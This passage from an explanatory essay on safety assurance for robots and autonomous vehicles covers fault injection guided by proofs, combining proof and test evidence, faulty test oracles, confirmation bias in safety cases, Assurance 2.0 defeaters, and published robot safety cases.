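Proofs can also help testers choose which delays to inject. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm exceeds its limit when *T*_d + *T*_b/2 is greater than 0.3 seconds. Injecting a detection delay of two seconds would only confirm that the arm travels too far, and a delay of 10 milliseconds is almost certainly harmless. With the light load, runs with detection times between about 0.21 and 0.24 seconds are the most informative, because the formula predicts that the result changes within that range. If the real arm exceeds its limit with a detection time of 0.19 seconds, some part of the model is wrong.

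Testers can also use a model to generate sequences of events. For the robot BERT 2, Webster and colleagues had a model checker find a sequence in which the person activates the robot, waits for the object, satisfies all three sensor conditions and receives the object. A program then filled in details such as the robot's starting position and the force of the pull, and ran the sequence in simulation. Random actions by a simulated person would seldom have completed the handover.

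Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023) tried to choose faults in a similar way in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*. In their traffic simulation, one car follows another along 750 metres of a three-lane road. The cars must reach the end without colliding and stay below 36 metres per second. They translated the simulator's vehicle models into logical formulas and used a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for faulty settings that would break a requirement. They could then test only those settings in the simulator.

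Farooqui and Sangchoolie also tried to have a program learn a formal model by experimenting with the simulator. The learned models became so intricate that the program often never finished. In both approaches, the number of possible situations grew too fast to search, a problem called *state-space explosion*, which adding faults makes worse. They present these as early experiments and don't report how many runs the method saved, so its benefit for a full robot is unproven.

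Analysis of a formal model can suggest faults only in the things the model represents. The first model of BERT 2 did not include the possibility of the robot dropping the object, so analysing it could not have suggested testing the grip. Somebody noticed the dropped objects while watching the simulation. It makes sense to keep part of the test budget for random or exploratory runs that do not depend on the model.

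### Are two kinds of evidence better than one?

If a proof and a set of tests each leave a 10% doubt about a claim, multiplying the two to get a doubt of 1% is correct only if the reasons for doubting the proof are independent of the reasons for doubting the tests.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated what happens when the reasons for doubting two lines of evidence are related. They consider a safety system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and the claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence is a successful formal verification against a specification and 4,602 tests in which a test oracle reported no failures. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle. They cautiously assume that any system passes verification against a wrong specification, and that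 a faulty oracle never reports a failure.

They describe an expert's beliefs with a Bayesian network and compute the remaining doubt, which is the probability that the claim is false. The table shows two of their examples and, for comparison, the result of multiplying the separate doubts.

| | Verification alone | Testing alone | Both | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
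| Second example | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

In the first example, adding a second kind of evidence removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt, a substantial reduction but much smaller than multiplying the probabilities would give. In the second example, verification adds little to the tests. The expert gives the specification and the oracle each an 80% chance of being correct, and puts the chance that both are wrong at 10%, compared with 4% if the two were independent.

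Such a link is easy to create by accident. Suppose the robot arm swings round while holding a long pipe, so that the far end of the pipe travels further than the gripper. If the same engineer wrote both the specification and the test procedure, and thought only of the gripper, the proof and the tests will both support the claim even though the pipe could hit somebody. This would be less likely if another team wrote the test procedure from the original list of hazards. The BERT 2 results are also linked, because the simulator, the formal model and the experiment all rely on the user being trained and attentive.

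### When a clean test record lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that supporting evidence can make a claim less credible. In one example, an expert starts 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After the system passes 17,921 tests in a row, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

This happens because the expert expected some failures. The expert thinks that, if the specification is correct, the system probably fails about once in 2,500 demands. That rate is low enough for the claim, but it should produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests. A clean record has two main explanations. The system may never fail, which the expert gave a probability of only about 0.4%, or the oracle may be missing the failures, which the expert gave about 0.6%. After the tests, the probability of a faulty oracle rises to 47%.

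A faulty oracle alone would only make the tests worthless. But this expert also believes that when the oracle is faulty, the specification is usually wrong too, and that a system built to a wrong specification would probably fail on about a third of demands. The probability that both the oracle and the specification are wrong rises from 0.4% to 33%, which accounts for almost all the loss of confidence.

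Littlewood and Wright found this case by searching numerically for strange results, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. In *Hugin Intro*, a set of slides on a Bayesian network program, Rushby notes that the paradoxes disappear if one line of evidence is an idealised verification that establishes perfection. Still, robot tests have produced records that look too clean. In the *EAST* fault-injection campaign, the fault-free runs recorded no safety failures because the scoring rule could not count any. Someone who knew how often capable policies break rules would have been right to suspect the scoring rule before concluding that the robot was safe.

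Engineers can rule out this explanation by testing the oracle. They could move the arm 0.16 metres after a mock freeze, or knock a cup over by hand, and check that the oracle records a violation. If the oracle detects all 60 planted violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which combines confidence from a proof with failure-free tests, requires the same check because it counts any failure the oracle misses as a pass.

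### Selective testing and confirmation bias

Evidence can be incomplete or misleading by accident, but the people who write a safety case also choose what goes into it, and they usually want the robot approved. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is a prominent critic of the whole safety-case approach. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises one of Leveson's objections, *confirmation bias*, which is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached.

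The standard example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* reports that the official review by Haddon-Cave found the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review treated the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". A robot company could make the same mistake by producing hundreds of pages of test results that don't cover the fault that eventually injures someone.

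The bias need not involve dishonesty. If the robot arm stops too late in a few braking tests, its engineers may blame a loose mounting or a cold brake and repeat only those tests until they pass. Every statement in their report may be true, but readers cannot tell from it that late stops occurred.

A less visible form is choosing tests that the robot would pass anyway. *Good's measure*, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* for examining evidence, exposes this. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, it is

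log[*P*(*E* | *C*) / *P*(*E* | not *C*)],

which compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Take the claim that the arm stops in time with every permitted load. A test with an empty gripper might have a 99% chance of a pass if the claim is true and a 95% chance if it is false. The ratio is 1.04 and its logarithm is close to zero, so the pass is almost no evidence. With the heaviest load in the worst pose, the chances might be 98% and 5%, a ratio of nearly 20. Fifty passes with an empty gripper would look more impressive in a report but add far less, because they all leave open the same question about heavy loads.

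Supporters of safety cases accept part of the criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they regard the risk of confirmation bias as credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

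Leveson also stated that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling would be dangerous under any regulations, so the comparison alone can't show that safety cases cause accidents. The objection about bias is stronger because it doesn't depend on accident statistics. It also applies to other methods of approval, including a list of passed tests, but a safety case may be more persuasive than its evidence deserves because it presents the selected results as an argument.

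### Writing the doubts into the safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method tries to counter the bias by making the search for objections part of writing the safety case. A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning might be wrong. The writers must record defeaters and answer each one with further evidence or a better argument. If they can't, they must show that the remaining risk is negligible and list the objection as a *residual doubt*. Conditions for a step of the argument, such as the accuracy of a model, go into a separate *sideclaim* because they are often the main source of doubt.

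For the robot arm, the record might begin like this:

| Defeater | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The braking tests used only a 1 kg load. | Tests with 6 kg show a braking time of 0.3 s. | Claim false; lower the speed |
| A frozen image may contain a changing timestamp, so no two images match exactly. | None yet. | Open |
| The far end of a long load travels further than the gripper. | The new limit on load length needs a calculation and a test. | Open |
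| The camera that measures stopping distance may be wrong. | Checked against a ruler before and after the tests. | Answered |

The second defeater would be serious. If the detector compares whole images, it would never recognise such a freeze, and the arm would keep acting on an outdated image. Tests that inject identical images would not have revealed this problem.

Bloomfield and Rushby have reviewers first check that the argument is logically sound, then challenge it with defeaters, and only then estimate their confidence in it numerically. This order keeps reviewers from accepting a flawed argument because its confidence estimate is high. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, before which managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

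If an argument needs all of its parts to be true, the doubt about its conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about its parts, even if those doubts are related. With 95% confidence in each of the three assumptions about the arm, and full confidence in the proof, confidence in the claim should be at least 100 − 3 × 5 = 85%. But Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding up doubts this way throughout a large safety case, because confidence in the top claim always comes out very low and hardly depends on the argument's structure.

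When two separate lines of evidence support one claim, the second can raise confidence. For example, a proof and a braking test may each address concerns that the other leaves open. Adding their doubts together is therefore also the wrong calculation in this case. For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence differently depending on why a claim has several parts.

Recording defeaters works well against carelessness but less well against bias, because a team that wants approval may list only the objections it can answer. Nobody on the BERT 2 project would have listed a dropped object as a defeater before the simulation showed one. It helps to have outsiders propose the defeaters and to give them time with the robot as well as the documents.

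### Robot safety cases in practice

Published safety cases for robots tend to be partial or hypothetical. Anderson and Dennis (2023) present one of the more detailed ones in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, which they wrote with comments from the British nuclear regulator and the Sellafield nuclear site. They consider an imaginary robot that surveys a deep pond of spent nuclear fuel, and propose two ways to keep it from hitting the walls or the contents.

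The first is a guard made of whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, a switch cuts power to the propellers. The guard works independently of the navigation software, and engineers can estimate how often it will fail because it has only a few simple parts. But it can only stop the robot, not steer it away. If it operates too often, the parts wear out and operators may be tempted to disable it, so the navigation software still has to avoid most obstacles.

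The second approach is a program that chooses an evasive manoeuvre using a set of rules. It acts if either a neural network processing camera images or a separate collision sensor detects an obstacle. Because Anderson and Dennis don't think engineers can yet make a safety claim for the neural network, the safety argument relies on the collision sensor. A model checker can explore the behaviour of the rules, but the available tool is academic software and can't check timing limits. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that the whiskers would be usable now, but they expect the second approach to need better tools first.

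British nuclear practice requires two lines of argument for safety equipment. Developers must show that they followed a sound process, and independent checkers must examine the finished software and the tests. These checks can include statistical testing. Separating the two roles reduces the risk that one person will make the same mistake in both the specification and the test oracle, though developers and checkers may still start from the same faulty list of hazards.

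Combining several proof tools is another practical difficulty. In *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues built a safety case for an inspection rover that visits hot spots on a map and returns to a charger. They identified 25 hazards and translated 28 requirements into formal logic. One prover ran out of time on some properties that another tool could verify, so they used both and combined the results in the safety case. The hazard analysis also led to design changes, such as adding a component that checks that the map doesn't place an obstacle and the charger in the same spot. The mission was invented, and the proofs rely on the sensors and battery behaving as modelled, so a real rover would still need physical tests.

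The drone project ASUMI, described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, went further towards a physical system. Its team studied a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the drone may lose its signal. The safety argument centres on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land after a failure. The hazards include a collision with mine equipment and, at worst, a fire or explosion. The team derived safety requirements from these hazards and looked for failures that could disable several parts at once. They then tested a real drone in the laboratory and used a simulator with mine tunnels and people. The workshop report still lists stronger evidence for harsh underground conditions as an open problem. For example, dust could block the camera's view when the drone needs to retrace its path.

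An underwater project in the same report involves a small vehicle that follows a pipe or cable on the seabed, using a neural network to interpret its sonar. The team verified properties of the network and of parts of the complete control loop, and validated models in simulation. While the vehicle moves, software computes which positions it could reach, given the uncertainty about its surroundings. The safety argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation, also covers faults, battery management and obstacle avoidance. The main difficulty is still that ocean currents and poor visibility limit how far anyone can trust the models behind the proofs.

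Companies that operate self-driving cars and trucks also write safety cases. Wagner (2026), in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, reports that methods for evaluating safety cases lag behind methods for writing them. Wagner's method compares a developer's argument with safety cases that other experts have reviewed, then assesses the quality of the evidence separately. Wagner has applied it to several developers during development, when an assessor can still ask for a missing test.
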